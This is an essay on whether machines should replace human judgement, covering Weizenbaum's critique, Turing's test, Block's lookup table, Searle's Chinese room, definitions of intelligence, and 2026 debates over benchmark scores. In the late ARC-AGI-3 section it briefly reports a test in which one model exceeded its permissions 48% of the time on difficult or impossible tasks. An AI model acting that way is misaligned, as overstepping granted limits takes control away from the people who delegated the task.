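# Should a machine decide because it can? Capability, intelligence and the replacement of human judgement

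## The objection and the words it uses

One question in the ethics of technology is on what grounds, if any, machines should replace human judgement in decisions that people have so far made about one another, such as the sentence a court passes or the treatment a psychiatrist recommends. A common argument for replacement is that if a machine does a task as well as a person, the machine should do it. The usual objection is that doing a task well does not prove that a machine has intelligence or judgement, and that even a machine with both might be the wrong one to decide.

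The objection took its modern form in the United States between about 1967 and 1976, in an essay by the planner Hasan Ozbekhan and a book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Computers were far less powerful then than they are now, but only some of Weizenbaum's arguments depended on that. Much of the later confusion comes from failing to separate those arguments from the rest.

### Why the two claims stand apart

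The belief that a machine has no judgement does not depend on the belief that it should not sit as a judge, or the reverse, though people who hold the first usually hold the second and tend to confuse them. A retired judge with excellent judgement, watching a trial from the public gallery, may understand the case better than the judge on the bench, but she still should not pass sentence. A surgeon may know better than the patient which operation would serve him, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The retired judge and the surgeon have real judgement, but the authority to decide belongs to an office or to the person whose body is at stake. If this is so between people, proof that a machine had judgement of the same quality would not settle who should decide.

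Conversely, a device with no judgement may be the right one for a job. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that in the 1950s Weizenbaum helped General Electric develop a system for the Bank of America that processed cheques by reading characters printed in magnetic ink. Clerks had done this work by hand, and the machine's lack of any understanding of money was no reason to keep them at it. A machine's lack of judgement counts against using it only if the decision calls for judgement. Someone who thinks sentencing does has to care whether the machine has any, but hardly anyone thinks this about processing cheques.

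Moral philosophers commonly assume that "ought" implies "can". Carter (2001) explains in *"Ought" implies "practical possibility"* that this means nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. So if a machine cannot do a task, the proposal to give it the task fails. But a machine that makes fewer errors than people do should decide only if we also assume that whoever makes the fewest errors should decide. That assumption is a value judgement, which is plausible for cheques but implausible for votes. Even if a program could tell with perfect accuracy which candidate would serve a citizen best, that would give nobody a reason to take away her ballot.

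"Can" does not imply "should not" either. Suppose someone learns that a program can now write convincing letters of condolence and concludes that no program should ever write one. He has assumed something, perhaps that such a letter is valuable because of the trouble the sender took. The assumption may be right, but he has to defend it as a value, and the program's skill does not support it. Kuipers (1976) made the general point in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, notes he wrote at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He distinguished descriptive statements, which can rest on scientific investigation, from prescriptive statements, which rest on values. He added that people who think value judgements are trivial tend to believe that conclusions about what to do follow directly from the data.

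### The terms

*Capability* means what tests show a system can do at a stated level of performance. For example, "finds nine in ten of the fractures that a panel of radiologists finds" is a capability in this sense, but "reads X-rays" is not, because it includes no level of performance.

*Judgement* means reaching a decision by weighing considerations that no agreed rule settles, and taking responsibility for the result. A magistrate weighing a first offender's prospects against the injury to the victim has no formula to follow, and she must defend her decision afterwards. *Calculation* means reaching a result by applying a procedure that someone can write down in full or a program can execute. Everything a computer does is therefore calculation, including generating the output of today's language models.

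These definitions do not rule out a judging machine. A procedure that a program can execute might still weigh considerations that no agreed rule settles, and it would then be both calculation and at least half of judgement. It is harder to imagine a machine doing the other half, which is standing behind the result. Weizenbaum drew the line more sharply. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he withholds the word "judgment" from decisions that come from logic alone, because such a decision is a determined calculation with only one possible outcome. Berry applies the same conclusion to ChatGPT. But the fact that every step was determined only describes how the result came about, and someone still has to show that a determined process cannot count as weighing.

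*Replacement* means that the machine's output takes effect without a person making the decision, while *advice* means that the output goes to a person who decides. The same program can be used for either. A score for the risk of reoffending is advice when a judge reads it, and replacement when a release order goes out automatically for everyone below a threshold. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan thought advice was the proper role. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) drew from the book the criterion that a competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. A manager who approves every output without examining it is not using the program as advice, even if it is described that way.

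Objections to replacing human judgement with a machine's are of two kinds. An *objection from competence* would lapse if the machine became good enough, while an *objection from principle* would remain however good it became. An objection is one of principle if it still holds under the *equal-accuracy assumption*, that the machine errs no more than the best human decider. This assumption removes the complaint that a program misunderstands defendants with strong accents, but not the complaint that the state owes a defendant a hearing before someone who can answer for the verdict. Objections from competence expire, sometimes quickly, and an institution that has relied on one alone will have no argument left when test results improve.

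### Ozbekhan and ELIZA

Ozbekhan reversed the philosophers' maxim in his essay *The Triumph of Technology*, subtitled "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", which the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, California, published in about 1967. He used the reversed maxim to describe a civilisation that regards technology as triumphant, where being able to do something comes to look like a reason for doing it. He argued that planners should instead establish norms first and then assess feasibility in the light of those norms, which would free policy from "expediency" and let people understand it in terms of "relevance". A court following this sequence would decide what it wants sentencing to achieve before looking at what any software can do.

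Ozbekhan wrote about planning in general, and Weizenbaum came to a similar idea through his own program. Born in Berlin in 1923, Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen and joined MIT in 1963. There he wrote ELIZA, which he published in 1966, to carry on typed conversations in English. The program scanned each sentence from left to right and looked up every word in a dictionary of keywords. When it found one, it applied a rule attached to that keyword, which took the sentence apart and built a reply from the pieces. Some keywords outranked others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because a person who says "everybody" usually has someone definite in mind, so the program could ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

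The keywords and rules were in a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who let clients do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because such a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the real world, so the program needed no information about it.

In a 1962 paper about a program that played five-in-a-row, which Berry also discusses, Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. ELIZA did so well by this standard that it alarmed him. People quickly became deeply emotionally involved with DOCTOR and addressed it in intimate terms.

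ELIZA is a very clear example of why performance does not prove judgement. Its author could point to every rule it followed, and none of them amounted to understanding. But ELIZA is poor evidence about other machines, because its reliance on tricks does not show that a later and very different program also relies on them.

### Deciding, choosing and instrumental reason

The central distinction in Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, is between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary, deciding is a computational activity that someone can ultimately program, whereas choice is the product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotion. Weizenbaum wrote that computers are capable of making judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but that they ought not to replace human judgement in such tasks. Teaching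 notes from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he would have kept from machines.

Weizenbaum's larger target was what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. Instrumental reason looks for efficient means to an end without examining the end itself. The critique of it goes back to the Frankfurt School, the German social theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. Another set of notes from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells his example from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel that moral opposition was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. They may have been quite competent at finding a substitute, but they had stopped asking whether anyone should be doing such a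 thing to the people on the ground. Weizenbaum borrowed the philosopher Hannah Arendt's description of the makers of American policy in those years, who "did not judge; they calculated".

In *Wisdom and Machines*, the political theorist Ian Angus (1979) gave a firmer basis than Weizenbaum had for the claim that more calculation would not supply what was missing. He points out that a formal rule works on objects stripped of their content, and nothing in the rule settles whether it fits the objects in front of you. A teacher tells a class that apples and oranges do not add, but they do add if they are counted as pieces of fruit. The arithmetic is the same both times, and the decision to treat them as one kind of thing came from outside it. Likewise, a sentencing formula that adds up previous convictions cannot settle whether a theft out of hunger and a theft for sport are two units of one quantity.

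This shows that someone or something has to make the prior decision, but not that only a human being could make it. Angus also saw a weakness in how Weizenbaum wrote at length about the defects of calculation but said little about what judgement is. In practice, a person who defends "judgement" without being able to describe it has little to offer in reply to a table of error rates.

### Alien, with no upper bound

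Weizenbaum's objection concerned the kind of intelligence a computer could have, not the degree. He wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer could in principle become. But people acquire their knowledge by living human lives, whereas a computer must acquire its knowledge from a different experience of the world, a process he called its socialization. He concluded that its intelligence must always be alien to human intelligence with respect to a certain range of human affairs. On this view, a machine could reason better than every judge and its intelligence would still be alien to what goes on in a courtroom.

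Readers began to miss the distinction almost immediately, and some still do. Just Tech summarises the book as holding that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. But Weizenbaum's sentence about wisdom concerns the present. He wrote that because we have no way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He did remain sceptical about future computers. In 1983, reviewing a book on Japan's Fifth Generation computer project for The New York Review of Books, he considered the prospects of full success very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. By laxer standards of intelligent performance, he thought not much remained to be done.

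The sentence about wisdom is an objection from competence, and it would lapse if machines became wise. On the same page, Weizenbaum also objected on principle. He wrote that computers may reach correct decisions in some cases, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should ...". This objection concerns how the machine reaches its decisions, so correct answers do not meet it. But he asserted it more than he argued for it. The most natural argument to supply is that the machine is alien to us, so its ruling on a person's life would rest on no acquaintance with living one. He would then have needed to explain what that acquaintance contributes apart from fewer mistakes. On the difference between human and machine socialization, he wrote that the answer was too obvious to need asking for. *Human-like Computers* complains in its preface, with some justice, that he never gave it.

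### The exchange of 1976

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and worked on it at Stanford, circulated a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book in March 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) listed the five main points McCarthy had found in the book and answered each, rejecting or recasting four of them.

| What McCarthy took the book to claim | Weizenbaum's answer |
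|---|---|
| Computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans | He had set no limit on their reasoning, only called their intelligence alien to some human affairs |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do | Yes, this was a main point |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world | Any system of thought impoverishes people's view when they take it for the only legitimate one |
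| Science is not the sole or main source of knowledge | McCarthy did not learn who his father was from science |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | Very few people are, though some of the views he discussed were dangerous; the Defense Department was, on the whole, bad |

The two men clashed most directly over machine psychotherapy. Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) narrowed his claim about knowledge. He now held only that science was the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, and he admitted that this wording did not satisfy him either. He kept his position on alienness, arguing that people who are both deaf and blind have a very different experience from others and still develop surprisingly similar views of the world, so a difference in experience need not prevent understanding. The example is evidence against the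 view that a particular set of senses is indispensable. It is weaker evidence against Weizenbaum's view, because the people McCarthy had in mind have human bodies and grew up in the care of other human beings.

McCarthy also refused to blame rationality for bad decisions. He wrote that when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions. The landmine story doesn't fit this explanation well, because everyone in it could have had the right figures. McCarthy could have replied that leaving out the moral question was itself a wrong assumption, and then their disagreement would have been mostly about vocabulary.

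He was on stronger ground when he asked for a criterion. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy wanted to know how a graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it. Buchanan pressed the same complaint. Weizenbaum urged scientists to refuse when an inner voice tells them that an act is wrong, but outsiders cannot hear that voice and are no safer for knowing that someone consulted it. Buchanan also set out the book as an argument in three steps:

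1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems.
3. Therefore it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs.

Set out like this, the argument depends on its moral premise, since the statement about computers proves little without it. Buchanan noted that the moral premise is hard to apply, because a secret ballot deliberately treats voters as anonymous and is better for it. He preferred the policy of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who would give to people what belongs to people and to computers what belongs to computers. That policy is uncontroversial but weak, because it doesn't say which decisions belong to whom. The demand for stated reasons is still fair, and it applies equally to anyone who wants to hand a decision to a machine because the machine performs it well.

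Two other readers conceded more than McCarthy did. One was the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, McCarthy's colleague at Stanford, who had written a review for the *New York Times*. In the text he sent to McCarthy, Lederberg (1976) accepted what he called a persuasive kernel, that the knowledge behind compassion and judgement needs the lifelong experience of having been human, or "of having shared love". He added a condition that defenders of human judgement tend to leave out, that the people we trust for ethical leadership must meet the same test. He dismissed the idea that the human brain is fundamentally incomprehensible as obscurantism. He also did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in picking out dangerous inventions, because machines that interpret speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible but might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. In another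 version of the text, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he warned in much darker terms against giving up responsibility for moral decisions through "lazy delegation to machines".

Kuipers agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people and make it unsuitable as a judge or a psychiatrist, but he called this a technical judgement, not a moral one. It follows that a machine that somehow closed the gulf would be fit to be a judge. Kuipers and Weizenbaum disagree on this point, although they agree about every machine then in existence. Kuipers also wrote that a human is responsible for any act of a machine until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a position that better performance alone would not change. Weizenbaum had feared in 1972 that in practice no human would be responsible.

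Today's language models look more like what Lederberg predicted than what Kuipers did. Kuipers thought it exceedingly unlikely that programmers without a deep theory of intelligence would produce intelligent programs. Lederberg expected programs to grow beyond anything their programmers had written in detail, so that each would be an experiment that only experience could validate.

Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still set no limit on how well machines might come to understand people. He called this "just an opinion" and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies. A court or hospital considering a particular system does not have to settle that dispute.

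### What to ask of a proposal

Anyone judging such an offer has to answer several narrower questions. The philosopher James Moor reduced them to two: what the machine can do, and why, given our values, it would be the better decider, though each of these contains several more. Capability comes first, because the other questions need answering only if the machine is capable.

1. Which decision would change hands, and is the proposal for replacement or for advice?
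2. What can the machine do, at what level of performance, and what evidence shows it? Can anyone mark its decisions right or wrong afterwards?
3. How does it compare with the people who make the decision now, counting their errors as well?
4. If it erred no more than the best of them, what reasons for a human decider would remain?
5. When a decision does harm, whom can others fairly blame, and who set the aims that the machine serves?
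6. Would the people subject to the decision accept it if they knew how it came about?
7. If a person is to check the output, can that person in practice change it?
8. Does the law already reserve the decision for a person?

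## What a capability test shows about intelligence

A capability test measures performance, but people often report the result as a measure of intelligence. The best-known argument for doing so dates from 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

### Turing's test

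Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then supposed that a machine took the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He thought the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

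The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if this standard were taken to the extreme, nobody could know that other people think, since the only way to be sure would be to be the other person. In practice, he wrote, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared his game to an oral examination, which a teacher uses to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do in a sonnet instead of "a summer's day", and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

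If Turing was right, a machine that passes his test gives us the same kind of evidence of thinking as a stranger does, and we may extend it the same courtesy of saying that it thinks. But a pass would not justify giving it any particular job. Under the rules, the witnesses can boast as much as they like, and the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration. Turing also expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away, whereas a bank hiring a clerk would want accuracy. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

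Failing a capability test also shows little about whether a machine is intelligent. Turing admitted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and such a machine could easily lose the imitation game. He called this objection very strong and set it aside only for machines that pass.

### Block's table of conversations

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made the conversation test as demanding as he could and then described a machine that would pass it with "the intelligence of a toaster". He began by removing the human interrogator. People are too easily fooled, as ELIZA had shown, and they might also reject an intelligent machine because of its odd style. The definition he wanted to refute was that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever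 they may be. His machine works as follows:

1. Consider every conversation that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A very large team picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, and records them. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
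3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
4. When the interrogator types another sentence, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one of those and prints the next line. It carries on like this for the hour.

The machine always replies sensibly, so it satisfies the definition. But if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the conversation began. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Onlookers think he is a genius until they learn how he does it.

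Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, though that processing need not resemble ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked quite differently. He ruled out only certain kinds of processing, including looking up the answer.

Nobody could build this machine, as Block's own calculation shows. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, the table needs some 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute one. He was right about that, but the size of the table still affects what we can infer from behaviour. Since no real machine can hold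 such a table, one that talks sensibly for an hour about any subject must be producing its answers in some other way, and its behaviour is evidence of that other process. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid this explosion of possibilities. Block answered that anyone who adds this condition to the definition of intelligence has already conceded that the inner workings matter.

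Language models can have a milder form of the problem with Block's machine. A model is not a table of conversations, but its training data may include a test's questions and answers. If so, its score partly reflects the cleverness of whoever wrote the answers. Anyone relying on the score should therefore ask whether the questions were new to the model.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written, without understanding a word. A computer running the same program would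 do nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that it would not understand Chinese either.

Thoughts are about things, a property that philosophers call intentionality. Searle considered it an empirical fact that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality. He therefore allowed that an artificial device could have it, but only if its builders duplicated those powers, which they could not do by programming alone.

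The best-known answer is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists first among those Searle considered. It holds that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese, and that the man is only one component, much like a computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that one head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese does not show that the other set lacks understanding. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, because each relies on an intuition about the whole system that the other does not share.

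Searle's Chinese room argument makes no difference to many delegation decisions, because Searle assumes the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A shipping company could use the room to translate its invoices without losing anything. But someone who writes to a friend in order to be understood would lose a great deal if the room replied instead, even if every reply were perfect.

### Reckoning and judgement

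The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that current AI systems are good at *reckoning*, skilful calculation with representations that mean something only to the system's users. *Judgement*, in his sense, requires commitment to the world that the representations describe. A radiologist who finds that two scans of the same patient contradict each other knows that both cannot be true of the patient, and it matters to her to find out whether one is wrong or somebody has mixed up the names. Cantwell Smith argued that neither the older rule-based AI nor deep learning was leading towards judgement, though he did not rule out that a machine could someday have it. He worried that institutions would give reckoning systems work that needs judgement, and that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect nothing more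 from each other.

A critic can reply that much of this is testable performance. A program can check its output for contradictions, lower its confidence and ask for another scan. Once it does, only the caring is missing, and Cantwell Smith has to explain what caring adds. He could answer that people who care about getting something right notice problems that nobody told them to look for. That is a prediction about error rates, and a good enough machine would refute it. He could also answer that a person who judges has to live with the result and defend it to others. This answer would hold however much the machine improved, but it concerns responsibility more than intelligence.

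### Two stricter definitions

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to replace the conversation test with a formula. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Υ(π) is its intelligence.
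- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. It measures success.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.
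- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. An environment that takes a program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count for more, but no environment counts for nothing.

A program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores very low, because chess contributes only one small term to the sum. The score therefore captures the "general" in general intelligence better than any list of school subjects. But nobody can calculate it, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The program's length also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a poor choice of language can badly distort the ranking of agents.

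The definition is also still open to Block's objection, because a large enough table of actions could come arbitrarily close to any agent's score. The rewards are set from outside, and an agent gets full credit for achieving a goal efficiently whether or not the goal is worth achieving. The formula therefore measures only what Weizenbaum called instrumental reason.

François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his reason, which is that a system with enough training data can become skilled without any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for how much the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before.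 Suppose one person learns to drive in twenty hours and another needs two thousand. They may end up driving equally well, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent in this respect.

This definition separates memorising from learning, which a plain score cannot do. It is harder to apply to a language model than to a person, because someone has to estimate how much relevant experience the model's training contained. Defenders of human judgement may also dislike its implication that a machine that learned faster than people from the same experience would count as more intelligent than they are, whatever happened inside it.

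### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their reasoning. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive. They judged machines the same way and found that current language models exceed what we demand of individual people. Their case follows Turing's "polite convention" of assuming that other people think, but has much more evidence behind it. They also denied that an intelligent system must set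 its own goals, since an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin soon replied in a comment on Daily Nous, arguing that background knowledge affects what behaviour proves. A glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a grocery shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. In the same way, we know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, so asking for more evidence from a machine is not bias. This is a good reason for caution, particularly when a company has trained its system to do well on the kind of task that testers use. Maudlin added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which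 is the question.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected to treating people and language models as two comparable black boxes. He wrote that we do not fully understand how the human mind works, but we know that a language model works by statistically optimised prediction of the next piece of text, which explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. A system would show general intelligence, he argued, only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour, people would fail it too, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

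For anyone considering delegation, the most useful reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. It describes a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but the grounds differed. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often withheld a firm verdict and mentioned the consequences of being wrong, whereas the models tended to give confident ratings even when they were told that the evidence was uncertain. A test that counted only how often the two agreed would have missed this difference. But a better test did detect it, so it is a measurable defect of particular models, and later ones may not have it.

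Some of their other evidence already looks dated. They wrote that language models' mathematical proofs came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that systems remained brittle outside curated tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with settling a longstanding open problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a broader claim that depends less on the latest results: better benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not assess all of them. It is right that better scores are not proof, but a test that covers some of the requirements still provides some evidence.

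Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separated the question of what intelligence is from the question of how we could find out whether something has it. Defining intelligence as the ability to do certain tasks confuses the two, because it treats evidence of intelligence as intelligence itself. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a related problem in the *Nature* comment, which first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the human tasks that need a body as an anthropocentric requirement.

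The Vatican had reached a similar view in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that its departments for doctrine and for culture issued in January 2025. According to the note, AI researchers understand intelligence as the ability to perform certain tasks, whereas human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and goodness. The note therefore describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. In a June 2025 message to an AI conference in Rome, Pope Leo XIV likewise warned against confusing access to data with intelligence.

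Much of this depends on a religious view of the person, but the note also contains an argument that others can accept. If we value people for the functions they perform, an unconscious patient seems to be worth less than a healthy one. That is a good reason not to measure human worth by performance, but a weaker reason not to define intelligence that way, because we can call a machine highly intelligent without thinking that a person's worth comes from intelligence.

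### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on one test, ARC-AGI-3. The test descends from a set of puzzles that Chollet published with his definition of intelligence in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he helped to found, runs it. A model has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, infer their rules and goals, and plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

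The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves, and it also determines what the model can remember. The details come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |
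| What carries over between steps | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning state, with long conversations compressed |
| What the score measures | How well the model handles new games under conditions that do not depend on its maker | How well the model handles them together with its maker's memory system |

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the gap reflected both a better model and different test conditions.

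OpenAI had argued in July that the standard conditions hide what its models can do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. The complaint is reasonable, since a person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly, but it does not make the higher score the true one. A buyer choosing between companies' models needs the standard figure. The adapter figure is closer to what a buyer will get from using Astra with OpenAI's memory system, although neither figure is a good guide to work unlike these games.

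By Chollet's definition, the result is impressive. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who praised how efficiently the model learns to deal with new environments. But the action count covers only Astra's experience in the games, while Chollet's definition also counts the experience it gained in training.

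ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is generally intelligent. Chollet had given the general reason in December 2024, when an earlier OpenAI model did well on the first version of the test. He wrote that passing the test does not amount to general intelligence, and that we will know a generally intelligent system has arrived when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. A perfect score on one set of games shows only that this set no longer contains such tasks.

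OpenAI tells customers on its launch page that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The evidence beside this claim is a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is useful to know when delegating work, but the test measures whether a model stays within limits set by someone else. A system could do that perfectly without weighing anything the rules leave open.

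### Which decisions turn on the debate

A bank that wants a machine to read cheques can ignore the question of intelligence. Its standard is *clear*, meaning that someone can mark each decision right or wrong afterwards. Next year's cheques will also look much like this year's. The bank needs an error rate, measured on its own cheques with the set-up it intends to use.

The debate begins to matter when the cases change. Suppose that an insurer has tested a program on ten years of claims for storm damage, and then a factory fire covers a town in a chemical that no policy mentions. The test results are little guide to how the program will handle these claims. It would help to know whether the program learns quickly from a few unfamiliar cases, which is Chollet's question, and whether its earlier success came from memorised answers, which is Block's. The *Nature* comment answers the complaint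 that language models learn inefficiently by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is correct for chess, because the rules stay the same, but not for the insurer, because the slower learner may still be making mistakes when the last claim is settled.

How a program reaches a decision matters most when the standard is *fuzzy*, meaning that nobody can mark the decision right or wrong even afterwards. A court can find out whether a man it released committed another crime, but not whether his sentence was just. A test can then only compare the program's sentences with those that judges would have passed, and the two may agree for different reasons, as they did when people and language models rated the news. Whoever hands over such a decision is therefore relying on a belief about whether the program weighs the considerations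 or merely reproduces the usual result. The court can get some evidence by changing one fact of a case at a time. If a theft out of hunger and a theft for sport get the same sentence, or if the sentence changes with the defendant's postcode, the program is not weighing what the judges thought it was.

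## Comparing the machine with the people it would replace

A court that finds a program wrong in one case out of ten still has to find out how often its judges are wrong before it can compare the two. James Moor of Dartmouth College built this comparison into a method in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), where he treated a computer's ability to decide as a matter for evidence, like the ability of a job applicant.

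### Moor's two questions

Moor wanted people to keep asking two questions for as long as a computer was in use. The *competence question* is what the computer can do and how anyone has shown it. The *value question* is why, given our values, it would be the better decider. In one of his examples, a company spokesman announces that the computer has decided on a 20% layoff, but it has only picked out the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. It is competent to sort people by length of service, but nobody has shown that it is competent to decide whether anyone should lose a job.

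Moor argued that computers can make decisions, which some of his readers would have denied. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a formula and changed the formula's weights as it gained experience. It improved until it beat a champion. The program found the options, evaluated them and selected one, and Moor saw no reason not to call this a decision. He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, which a judge loses on retirement even if the ability remains.

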